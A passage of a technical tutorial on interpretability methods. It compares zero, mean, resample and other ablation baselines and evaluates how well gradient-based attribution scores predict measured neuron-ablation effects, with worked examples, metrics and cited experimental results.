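| Zero | 0 | a · gradient | The whole activation |
| Mean | The neuron's average ā over a set of prompts | (a − ā) · gradient | The activation's departure from its average |
| Resample | The value a′ from another prompt | (a − a′) · gradient | Whatever differs between the two prompts |

We can split the score for zero ablation into two parts:

a · gradient = ā · gradient + (a − ā) · gradient

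The ā term comes from the constant signal the neuron sends on every prompt in the set. Mean ablation removes only the a − ā term, which comes from information specific to the prompt. If a neuron's activation is 2.6, its average is 2.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the predicted drop is 1.04 for zero ablation and 0.04 for mean ablation.

Resampling from many prompts and averaging the scores gives the same prediction as mean ablation, because the average of a′ is ā. The measured drops can still differ. Suppose F = 5 + 3a − a², the function from the background section, and the neuron's activation is 2 on the current prompt, 0 on half of the other prompts and 4 on the rest. Its average over the other prompts is 2, so mean ablation leaves F at 7. Resampling gives F = 5 or F = 1, an average drop of 4. The first-order prediction of the average drop is zero in both cases.

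When replacement activations come from other prompts, the choice of those prompts determines which information is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Using activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question, while using activations from an Italian translation changes the language but keeps the landmark. If the original prompt asks about a capital, replacing activations with their average over questions about capitals preserves that information, while using an average over random text removes it.

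Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and a model may never have produced a zero at that point in its network. It may never have produced the average value there either. Kramár and colleagues therefore exclude both from their main definition and use only values that the model produces on some prompt.

### An additive effect with no information about the question

Yavuz shows how much the replacement value can matter. Qwen3-0.6B answered 10 questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The output measure was the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other one. Yavuz zeroed every neuron in two layers, one at a time, and chose the six with the largest measured effects and the six with the next largest first-order estimates. Yavuz then measured every subset of these 12 neurons.

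Zeroing the whole group lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers changed almost nothing. The effects were nearly additive. The sum of the drops measured for single neurons explained 99% of the variation in the drops measured for subsets, with a slope of 1.00, and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably. When Yavuz rephrased the questions, the subsets kept nearly the same order. On 10 new questions, zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24%.

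These results are weaker evidence than they would normally be that the neurons help the model to recall capitals, because the margin barely changed when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions. It changed by less than 1% if the other question had the same correct letter and by about 1% if it had the other letter. Replacing the activations with their average over other questions also had almost no effect.

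The difference arose because the activations barely varied between questions. Their median size was 2.53, but they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zero ablation therefore moved them about 21 times as far as mean ablation did, and it removed an almost entirely constant signal. The model needs that signal to answer well, but the signal holds no detectable information about Paris or Stockholm. A contrast score between two of these questions would have ranked such neurons near the bottom, like neuron A in the earlier table.

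One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all 10 questions, and still did when Yavuz swapped the options. This suggests the effect is mostly indirect. A neuron with a constant activation that wrote directly in favor of "A" would raise the margin when A is correct and lower it when B is correct. To support the correct letter in both cases, its output has to interact with something in later layers that depends on the question. A direct score would therefore get the sign wrong on some questions, while a gradient score could still be right.

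The predicted effect of an ablation can thus be accurate even when the ablation reveals little about how the model answers a particular question. Additivity shows that the arithmetic works for the chosen replacement value, but not what the neurons represent. A comparison with random neurons doesn't show this either, because most random neurons do not send a strong constant signal. Repeating the ablation with replacement values from similar prompts is a better test. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions like the one about *The Lion King*, such values did disrupt the answers, so not every group of neurons behaves like this one.

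Zero ablation is still the right choice for some purposes, such as testing the effect of permanently deleting neurons to make a model smaller or to stop a repetition loop. Deletion removes the neurons' constant signal as well as the variation around it.

### How often zero and mean ablation agree

Yavuz's result may be unusual, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its own zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and finds broadly the same results. It covers six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. A task's circuit consists of the neurons that rank in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples. Ablating each model's circuits on every task gives 180 accuracy drops for each of the two scoring methods, integrated gradients and RelP. The correlation between the drops under zero and mean ablation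 is 0.86 for integrated gradients and 0.80 for RelP. It rises to between 0.91 and 0.98 for smaller circuits, whose neurons must rank in the top 10% on at least 75% or 85% of the examples.

Average effects were also similar. With integrated gradients, the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit exceeded the loss from ablating a random set of the same size by 49% of the original accuracy, under both kinds of ablation. With RelP, the difference was 50% under zero ablation and 45% under mean ablation. The circuits looked somewhat more specific under mean ablation. With integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 36.1 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did, compared with 29.4 points under zero ablation. We would expect this if zero ablation also removes constant signals that several tasks need.

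Much of the difference from Yavuz's results is probably due to how the neurons were selected. Both scoring methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* multiply by the difference in activation between two prompts, which favors neurons whose activations vary. Yavuz selected neurons by the effect of zeroing them, which favors large activations whether or not they vary. The agreement between the two ablations is therefore good evidence for circuits selected by contrasting two prompts, but it may not extend to neurons selected by a · gradient. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the two ablations cause drops of the same size, which a numerical prediction requires.

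### Other replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) looks for a more neutral replacement value than zero or the mean. It distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm a model: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive contradictory signals. To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average over a set of prompts. No other replacement chosen independently of the prompt, even a random one, can do less damage on average, because its average damage is an average over constants that are each at least as harmful as the optimal one.

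Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, again with sentences about two people. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. If their interpretation is right, most of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. They did not test single MLP neurons in this comparison, so the proportions may differ for them. The first-order formula works for an optimal constant as for any other r, but finding the constant requires optimizing over many prompts. That takes far more computation than running the ablation, so the method is hard to combine with quick predictions.

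In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed peak ablation, which replaces an activation with its most common value. They studied the coordinates that enter the output matrix of attention blocks. Most have values centered on zero, but a minority do not, and some have two separate peaks. When a neuron has two peaks, its average activation can lie between them, at a value it rarely takes.

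Ablating a random half of these coordinates in Mistral 7B lowered its next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with the most common value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. With activations from random or generated text, accuracy fell to between 18% and 27%. The most common value had only a small advantage over the mean and zero, and in an image model there was no clear difference among the three. If a neuron's activation is nearly constant but far from zero, as in Yavuz's experiment, its mean, its most common value and its value on a similar prompt are almost the same, so only zero ablation changes its activation much.

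## Scoring predictions against measured drops

Testing a prediction requires running the ablation it is meant to replace, so researchers test a sample of ablations and rely on the scores for the rest. Making the other choices before seeing the measured drops keeps researchers from adjusting those choices to fit the drops.

### The procedure

1. Fix the output measure F, the replacement value and the token positions.
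2. Split the prompts into two sets and choose the neurons on the first set.
3. Compute signed scores on the second, held-out set and write down the predicted drops.
4. Ablate the neurons on the held-out prompts and record the measured drops.
5. Compare the two lists of numbers.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with random neurons, taking as many from each layer as the chosen set has.

Step 1 comes first because its choices can change the result, as the previous section showed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave these choices implicit. Computing scores on the held-out prompts in step 3 is fair because it uses only the run without ablation.

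*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model compares numbers. It ranks the neurons of two MLP layers by attribution patching on one set of examples, then tests the top neurons on separate examples against two random sets of neurons of the same size.

Random neurons should come from the same layers as the high-scoring ones, because ablating a typical neuron can have a much larger effect in one layer than in another. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) zeroed 20 high-scoring neurons in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 60.6% to 37.1%. With 20 random neurons per layer, accuracy was 60.4%. The random sets also test the predictions. If their predicted drops are near zero but their measured drops are large, the ablation is doing damage that the scores don't capture.

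### What each measure misses

Suppose the predicted drops for four neurons are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the measured drops are 1.4, 2.8, 4.2 and 5.6. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is 29% too small.

| Measure | Definition | Value here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How close the points lie to some straight line | 1.00 | Predictions that are all too small, or all off by the same amount |
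| Rank (Spearman) correlation | The Pearson correlation of the ranks | 1.00 | The sizes of all the drops |
| Slope | Sum of predicted × measured, divided by the sum of predicted² | 1.40 | Scatter around the line |
| Mean absolute error | Average distance between predicted and measured | 1.0 | Whether that is large compared with the drops |
| Relative error | Sum of those distances, divided by the sum of the absolute measured drops | 29% | Whether predictions are too large or too small |
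| Sign agreement | Share of neurons whose two drops have the same sign | 100% | The sizes of all the drops |
| Recall of the largest effects | Share of the k largest measured drops that are also among the k largest predicted drops | 100% | Everything outside the top k |

A few large effects can determine a Pearson correlation. If the measured drops of five neurons are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 10, and the predicted drops are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 10, the Pearson correlation is 0.999 and the rank correlation is 0. The prediction is correct for the neuron with the largest drop, but the other four are ranked in reverse order. Reporting both correlations makes such cases visible.

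Neither Pearson nor rank correlation shows whether the predictions have the right size, because halving every prediction would leave both unchanged. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation is 0.946 and the rank correlation is 0.972. The paper nevertheless presents these as evidence that the estimates from attribution patching match the true effects in size as well as in order. In the other model, π0.5, the correlations are 0.089 and 0.097, so a good result on one model doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

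The slope compares the sizes of the predicted and measured drops. The formula in the table fits a line through the origin, because a predicted drop of zero should go with a measured drop of zero. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too small on average. Some papers instead fit a line that predicts the predicted drop from the measured one, which would give a slope of 0.71 in this example instead of 1.40. Large errors can cancel and still give a slope of 1, so the slope needs an error measure beside it.

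Relative errors from different papers may have different denominators. Zhang and colleagues use the definition in the table. Predicting zero for every neuron then gives an error of 100%, so a method with a higher error is worse than predicting no effect. Zhang and Wang average the errors of the five components with the largest effects and divide by the range of the measured effects. The table has only four neurons, so averaging over all of them gives 1.0/4.2, or 24%, for the same predictions that have a 29% error under the table's definition.

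Sign agreement counts a neuron with a drop of 0.001 as much as one with a drop of 5. Its chance level also depends on the data. If 90% of the measured drops are positive, always predicting a positive drop gives 90% agreement.

Recall is useful for finding the most important neurons, but it requires exact measurements for all the candidates. It can also change with the size of the intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, added multiples of a feature's direction to a model's activations and checked whether the feature with the largest gradient also had the largest measured response. It did in all 28 combinations of model and task when the additions were small, but in 5 when they were five times the feature's maximum activation, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

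A related measure, the top-k drop, requires only one ablation per prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines it as the fall in the log-probability of the model's output after removing the k highest-scoring parts. It shows whether a method finds parts that matter, but not whether the scores predict the size of the drop.

### Correlation across prompts and across neurons

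A correlation also depends on what varies from one point to the next. The table uses invented values for three neurons on three prompts, listing the predicted drop before the measured one.

| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| B | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 4 and 6 |
| C | 9 and 7 | 8 and 8 | 7 and 9 |

On any one prompt, the correlation between predicted and measured drops across neurons is 1, because both are largest for C and smallest for A. For any one neuron, the correlation across prompts is −1, because the predicted drop is largest where the measured drop is smallest. Pooling all nine pairs gives a correlation of 0.80, which reflects neither pattern. Each neuron's average predicted drop also equals its average measured drop, so comparing averages would reveal no error.

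Choosing which neurons to ablate requires a high correlation across neurons, while predicting which prompts the ablation will affect requires a high correlation across prompts. Neither correlation shows whether neurons' scores can be added to predict the drop from ablating them together. Testing that requires ablating groups of neurons, and each measured drop in the table comes from ablating only one.

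### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests summed attribution scores on many random groups. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for a different problem, predicting how a model would behave if retrained on part of its training data. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets of equal size, averaged over test examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to removing random parts of a prompt.

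For neurons, the calculation on one prompt has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the neurons, all of the same size.
2. Add the signed scores in each subset to get its predicted drop.
3. Ablate each subset and measure the drop.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured drops.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues sum the scores of the remaining parts and compare the total with the remaining output. This reverses both rankings, so the correlation is the same.

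Comparing subsets of equal size matters because removing more neurons usually has a larger effect. Suppose that 12 neurons have additive effects, half of them 0.5 and half 1.5, and a useless method gives every neuron a score of 1. Over all possible subsets, its predictions still correlate with the measured drops at 0.89, because each prediction equals the number of neurons removed. If every subset has six neurons, the method predicts the same drop each time, which makes its failure obvious.

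The subsets also need to contain neurons that affect the output. Ablating most random groups of 50 neurons from a whole model would have almost no effect, leaving little variation to correlate with the predictions. Researchers can draw larger subsets, or draw them from neurons they have already chosen, as Yavuz did with groups of 12.

The LDS is a rank correlation, so it has the limitation described earlier, and predictions that are all half the right size can have a perfect LDS. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves a rank correlation unchanged, and also reports squared-error measures.

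### Two earlier tests of summed scores

In their 2018 test on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used absolute errors instead of correlations. For each image, they took the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from those on an all-black image, and replaced their activations with the all-black values. The error was the absolute difference between the neurons' summed scores and the measured change in F, the logit of the top class minus the average logit over all classes.

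| Method | Mean error, first convolutional layer | Mean error, second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × change in activation | 457 | 255 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 458 | 256 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422 | 146 |

DeepLIFT replaces gradients with rules for dividing a change in output among the inputs that caused it. It was clearly the most accurate in the second layer and took about 15 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for integrated gradients. These errors show which methods are more accurate, but judging whether an error of 146 is small would require knowing the average size of the measured changes.

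In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) took a more direct approach to additive scores, called COAR. They ablated random subsets of a model's components thousands of times, setting the components' weights to zero, and used linear regression to find the scores whose sums best fitted the measured outputs. The measured output F was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. They tested the scores on new random subsets by computing the Pearson correlation between summed scores and measured outputs for each example, then averaging across examples.

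In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the components were 22,720 convolutional filters. Shah and colleagues fitted COAR's scores to 100,000 ablations, each removing 5% of the filters. On new subsets of the same size, the correlation was 0.65. The best alternative, adding up the exact effects of ablating each filter alone, reached 0.34, and gradient estimates and conductance did no better. Exact single-component effects can therefore add up to poor predictions when an ablation removes over 1,000 components. COAR does better here because its scores reflect a component's average effect when about 5% of the others are missing too.

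The method also worked on language models. Shah and colleagues divided GPT-2 into 64,512 weight vectors from its attention and MLP layers and ran 200,000 ablations on short children's stories. The correlation was 0.89 for subsets of 1% of the components, 0.85 for 2.5% and 0.83 for 5%. For Phi-2 answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlations were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58.

COAR shows that additive scores can predict large random ablations fairly well, at least in relative terms. But fitting the scores takes far more forward passes than most researchers would need to run the ablations they care about. Fewer passes may be enough, though. On a smaller image classifier, fitting the scores on a fifth as many ablations lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65.

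### Three validations from 2026

Guo and colleagues tested gradient predictions on features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of thousands of features, few of them active at once. A feature is a direction in the residual stream instead of a single neuron, but its score is still activation times gradient. The researchers selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on prompts from a separate set of 1,755. Each ablation zeroed one feature at every position except the first. F was the log-probability of the correct answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task.

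| Model | Ablations | Sign agreement | Pearson correlation | Mean absolute error | Error with an average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 0.60 | 0.097 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 0.57 | 0.082 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.032 |

GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B have almost the same sign agreement but very different correlations. A correlation of 0.57 means that a linear fit to the predictions explains only about a third of the variation in the measured effects. For the Gemma models, then, the gradient is a good guide to whether removing a feature will raise or lower the answer's probability, but a much weaker guide to how much. When the average gradient from similar prompts replaces the prompt's own (last column), the error roughly doubles for GPT-2 and more than triples for Llama.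 This is good evidence for computing scores separately on each prompt.

Guo and colleagues also tested a linear probe fitted to how the output varies with a feature across prompts. Its predictions had the right sign in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing because the probe uses only the last token position. When a feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, which the researchers counted as a disagreement.

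*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* tests a much simpler score, called impact, which is the absolute value of x_in, the linear input of a gated neuron. It uses no gradient or output weights. The test ranks the neurons in each layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by impact on 500 samples and divides them into 122 bins of 50. It then zeroes one bin at a time, in every layer at once, and records the absolute change in the model's loss. The correlation between average impact and loss change is 0.71.

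This correlation is weak evidence about individual neurons. Ablating the top bin changed the loss 159 times as much as ablating bins in the middle, so a few bins may account for much of the correlation. In another of the paper's experiments, zeroing fewer than 30 neurons with high average impact lowered benchmark accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Zeroing the same number of neurons whose impact differed most between a benchmark's examples and random text lowered accuracy by 17.8 points. This fits the earlier point that a neuron's activation alone does not determine its effect on the output.

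Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, scored components larger than neurons, such as attention heads and whole MLP layers, in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One score measures how strongly a component's output feeds into the neurons of all later MLPs, and the other measures how strongly it feeds into later attention heads. They computed the scores on 1,000 sentences. They then subtracted the component's output from the input to the later MLPs or attention heads, and measured the change in perplexity (how badly the model predicts text) on 200 held-out sentences.

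Within a layer, the average rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.96 for the MLP score and between 0.72 and 0.86 for the attention score. Chen and colleagues regard this as a stricter test than pooling all layers, because components in the same layer feed into the same later ones. But they tested only five components per layer, so the figure for any single layer is very rough. Swapping two neighbors in a perfect ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

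The impact and interaction scores are never negative, and their units differ from the measured change. These two tests can therefore show that higher scores go with larger effects, but not whether a sum of scores predicts a drop.

### What binning and spreading do to a correlation

Binning raises a correlation by averaging out variation that the score doesn't predict. Suppose the predictable part of single-neuron drops has a variance of 1 and the rest has a variance of 9. The correlation across single neurons is then 1/√10, or 0.32. Averaging over bins of 50 neurons with similar scores shrinks the unpredictable variance to 9/50 = 0.18. The correlation rises to 1/√1.18, or 0.92, even though the score predicts the effect of ablating one neuron no better than before.

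Binning can be justified, as in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph*, which uses it because zeroing a single neuron changes the loss so little that noise dominates. The result then applies only to bins, so a paper should also report the correlation for single neurons.

Chen and colleagues chose their five components per layer to cover the range of scores, which also raises the correlation. If the predictable part and the errors both have a variance of 1 in a random sample, the correlation is 0.71. A sample with more extreme scores might raise the predictable variance to 9, and the correlation would then be 0.95 with errors of the same size. Testing only the top-scoring neurons lowers the correlation, because their scores are similar. Correlations from samples chosen in different ways are therefore hard to compare. In this example, the mean absolute error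 is a better basis for comparison because it would be the same in both samples.

### Common pitfalls

Choosing neurons and testing them on the same prompts makes them look more important than they are. If 1,000 neurons had a true average drop of zero, but their averages over a small set of prompts varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ten with the largest average drops would average about 0.26 on those prompts and about zero on new ones. This problem shows up as a drop that shrinks on held-out prompts. In Yavuz's study of capital cities, the drop shrank only slightly, from 27% to 24%.

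Rounding error can be larger than a small drop. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so a logit of 20.05 becomes 20. If the final logits are in this format, single-neuron drops will often be exactly zero or another multiple of 0.125. Rounding also affects activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) finds that changing only the batch size, the number of prompts processed together, moved a Gemma model's activations by a median of 0.49%. Switching from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 at the same batch size moved them by 0.44%.

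The untouched and ablated runs should use the same batch size, and the final logits should be in 32-bit precision. The difference between two runs of the untouched model with different batch sizes is an estimate of the noise. Drops smaller than this can't be attributed to ablating the neuron.

Near-zero effects can make a good method score poorly. Most neurons barely affect any given F, so a correlation over all of them depends partly on noise, and sign agreement among the smallest drops falls toward 50%. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a similar problem with scores for tokens. The correlation between integrated gradients and ablation effects was lower when the test included every token, probably because most tokens had low scores. A plot of measured against predicted drops shows the problem as a dense cloud around the origin, with a clearer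 trend farther out. It also helps to compute sign agreement separately for large and small drops. The cutoff should depend on the noise estimate or the predicted drop, because choosing it after looking at the errors would make the method look better than it is.

Even an accurate prediction is hard to interpret without a control. A large measured drop may only show that the model is fragile, in which case ablating random neurons from the same layers would cause similar drops. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* uses two random draws, which are enough to detect a large difference between the chosen and random neurons but give only a rough idea of how much random sets vary. Predictions also need a baseline. Shuffling the scores among the neurons within each layer and recomputing the correlation shows how much of it comes from knowing the layer alone.

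## Errors for single neurons and how to correct them

Any error in the estimate for a single neuron carries over into the predicted drop for a group. The single-neuron error has an exact formula, which also shows what a correction must supply.

### The exact error of a first-order estimate

Suppose an ablation moves one neuron's activation from a to zero. If F is smooth, then

measured drop = a · F′(a) − a² · ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · F″((1 − t)a) dt

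Here t goes from 0 at the original activation to 1 when the activation is zero. The first term is the predicted drop, and the second is the whole error. The factor 1 − t gives the most weight to curvature near the original activation and none to curvature at zero. These weights add up to one half, so the error is half a weighted average of the curvature, times the square of the original activation.

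When the curvature is constant, the error is exactly the curvature term from the background section, −½a²F″(a). Otherwise, the error also includes a remainder. Zhang and Wang show that this remainder is at most L · |a|³/6 when the curvature changes by at most L per unit of activation.

The function 5 + 4 tanh(a) has a large remainder. At a = 2, the predicted drop is 0.57 and the curvature term adds 1.09, for a total of 1.66, but the measured drop is 3.86. The function curves most sharply near a = 0.66 and is almost straight at a = 2, so the curvature at the original activation accounts for only about a third of the error.

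Zhang and Wang estimated L for attention heads and found that its median in GPT-2 fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. This would be expected, since a later component has less of the network after it. But Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, so depth alone doesn't reliably predict accuracy.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact activation patching in models ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. Their prompts were sentences about two people, sentences about spans of years, and factual statements. To make the altered prompts, they swapped the names in the sentences about people and replaced one token with a random one in the others. F was the log-probability of the correct next token.

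Zhang and Wang's headline errors cover 14 combinations of model and task. On the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% of the range of true effects (Gemma-2-2B on spans of years) and 69% (Pythia-410M on facts). All of these components are attention heads. Zhang and Wang also report the median relative error for each type of component, which is more useful here because this section is about neurons.

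| Component | Models | Attribution patching | With second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Four, up to 2 billion parameters | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neurons, before the nonlinear function | GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Neurons, after the nonlinear function | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Output of a whole MLP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 16% |
| Whole residual stream | GPT-2, Pythia-410M | 42–45% | 14% |

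The third row uses the subject's usual definition of activations. Estimates for these activations are about as accurate as those for heads, and far more accurate than those for a whole MLP or residual stream. However, in an early comparison from 2023, Syed and colleagues checked estimates against exact effects for edges, the connections between components, and found an R² of only 0.27.

The 69% error is weak evidence about curvature. With enough steps, integrated gradients along one head's own path should bring the error close to zero. But ten steps reduced it only from 69% to 64% for Pythia-410M on facts, and from 52% to 41% for Gemma-2-2B. A different method with five second-order steps gave almost the same results, so more steps would probably not help. The rest of the error must have another cause, perhaps a mismatch between the intervention the researchers measured and the one they estimated.

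The error also depends on the replacement value. For Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7% when the new activations came from a prompt with one random token, 16% when they came from an unrelated prompt, and 18% when they were zero. We would expect this if unrelated prompts and zeros move activations farther. But for Pythia-410M on sentences about two people, the error was lower with zeros (9%) than with activations from another prompt (13%).

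*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found no statistically significant correlation between estimated and measured effects in the robot model π0.5. The estimates were worst when a direction in the instruction was reversed, such as from "left" to "right". In several layers, they were slightly positive, at most 0.0013, while the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.25, still too low to be useful. The study patched the attention output of whole layers, so estimates for single neurons in the same model might be more accurate.

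### Where the curvature comes from

A neuron's own nonlinear function causes error only if we take the gradient with respect to the neuron's input. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input falls from 2 to −1, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to F. The activation falls from 2 to 0, so F drops by 1. The gradient with respect to the activation predicts this drop exactly. The gradient with respect to the input predicts a drop of 3 · 0.5 = 1.5, because it also counts the fall from 0 to −1, where ReLU is flat and the activation doesn't change.

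GPT-2 and Pythia have no gating, so replacing a neuron's input has the same effect on the rest of the model as replacing its activation with the matching value. In Pythia-2.8B, estimates from inputs had a median error of 35%, compared with 6% for estimates from activations. Most of that difference must therefore come from the function that turns the neuron's input into its activation.

Zhang and Wang nevertheless conclude that this function is not the main source of error, even for estimates from inputs. They compared its curvature with the curvature of F. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of only 0.04, and using the function's curvature as a correction gave errors above 750%. But the chain rule offers another explanation. If z is the input and a = f(z), then

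curvature of F with respect to z = F″(a) · f′(z)² + F′(a) · f″(z)

The function's curvature, f″(z), is multiplied by F′(a), which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. So f″(z) alone could be nearly uncorrelated with the total even if the term containing it caused most of the error. Their conclusion does hold for estimates from activations, which don't involve f.

**Attention.** Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to address two known problems, saturated attention weights and effects that cancel. AtP* recomputes the attention weights when a patch changes a query or key, the vectors that determine what a head attends to. It also repeats the backward pass with different layers blocked, which makes positive and negative effects less likely to cancel. In Zhang and Wang's reimplementation, AtP* reduced the error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. The error for neuron inputs fell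 only from 35.2% to 33.8%, as we would expect, since AtP* mainly corrects attention.

Nanda called layer normalization "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for attribution patching. To test this, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced each input-dependent divisor with a constant, one normalization step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals.

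Removing normalization did not make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues patched the residual stream of GPT-2 Small on 480 prompts about two people, and compared the model without normalization to one with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. The average improvement across layers was −0.026 in normalized logit difference, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Attention and MLPs are therefore more likely than normalization to cause most of the error, at least for patches this large.

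Direct scores did benefit from removing normalization. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, the direct effect on the correct token's logit differed by 49% on average from the score computed with a fixed divisor. Without normalization, the difference was zero. The divisor has such a large effect because it rescales the whole logit, not just the part the head contributes. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 20, and removing it shrinks the divisor by 1%. The new logit is 19.5/0.99 = 19.70, so the drop is 0.30 instead of the predicted 0.5. If the head instead added 0.5 to a logit difference of 4, the drop would be 0.46, much closer to the prediction. This is another reason to predict a logit difference instead of a single logit.

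Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through the normalization divisor. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights but shift all logits about equally. Replacing their activations with averages made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the model without normalization. A direct score for a logit difference would be close to zero for these neurons, whereas a gradient score would include their effect on the divisor.

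The choice of output measure can affect the error, because softmax adds curvature when F is a log-probability. For 128 neuron inputs in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 33% for a single logit, 39% for a logit difference and 41% for a log-probability. The confidence intervals overlap, so here the output measure mattered much less than the choice between inputs and activations. It can matter far more when the model is nearly certain, as in the two-token example.

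### Correcting with second derivatives

One way to reduce the error is to add the curvature term to the estimate. For one neuron, this takes two backward passes. The first gives the gradient of F. We multiply that gradient by the planned change in the activation, and the second pass differentiates the product, which gives the curvature times the change. Multiplying this by half the change gives the missing term. For a component with many coordinates, such as an attention head, the same procedure gives a Hessian-vector product without requiring us to compute the whole Hessian, which is the table of all second derivatives.

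If the curvature varies a lot, we can split the change into K equal steps and recompute both derivatives at the start of each one. Zhang and Wang prove that this shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

In the example with two tokens, zeroing the neuron lowered the margin from 4 to −1. The table gives several estimates of the drop in the chosen token's log-probability.

| Method | Backward passes | Predicted drop |
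|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the original activation | 1 | 0.09 |
| With the curvature term | 2 | 0.31 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 1 | 0.91 |
| Five second-order steps | 10 | 1.26 |
| Gradients at the midpoints of five steps | 5 | 1.29 |
| Measured drop | – | 1.30 |

A single correction reduces the error only a little here, but using the gradient from halfway along the path reduces it much more. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this midpoint gradient in its first-order analysis of activation patching. The resulting estimate is exact whenever F is quadratic, because the slope at the middle of a parabola equals the average slope between the ends.

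Zhang and Wang's results for attention heads also show that a single correction can help but is risky. The figures are average errors for the five most important heads.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two people | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two people | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
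| Llama-3.1-8B, two people | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, two people | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Five corrections take ten backward passes per head, the same number as ten steps of integrated gradients. The two methods had statistically indistinguishable errors on seven of nine tasks, and five corrections had lower errors on the other two. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B because they estimated that it would take 25 GPU-days per task.

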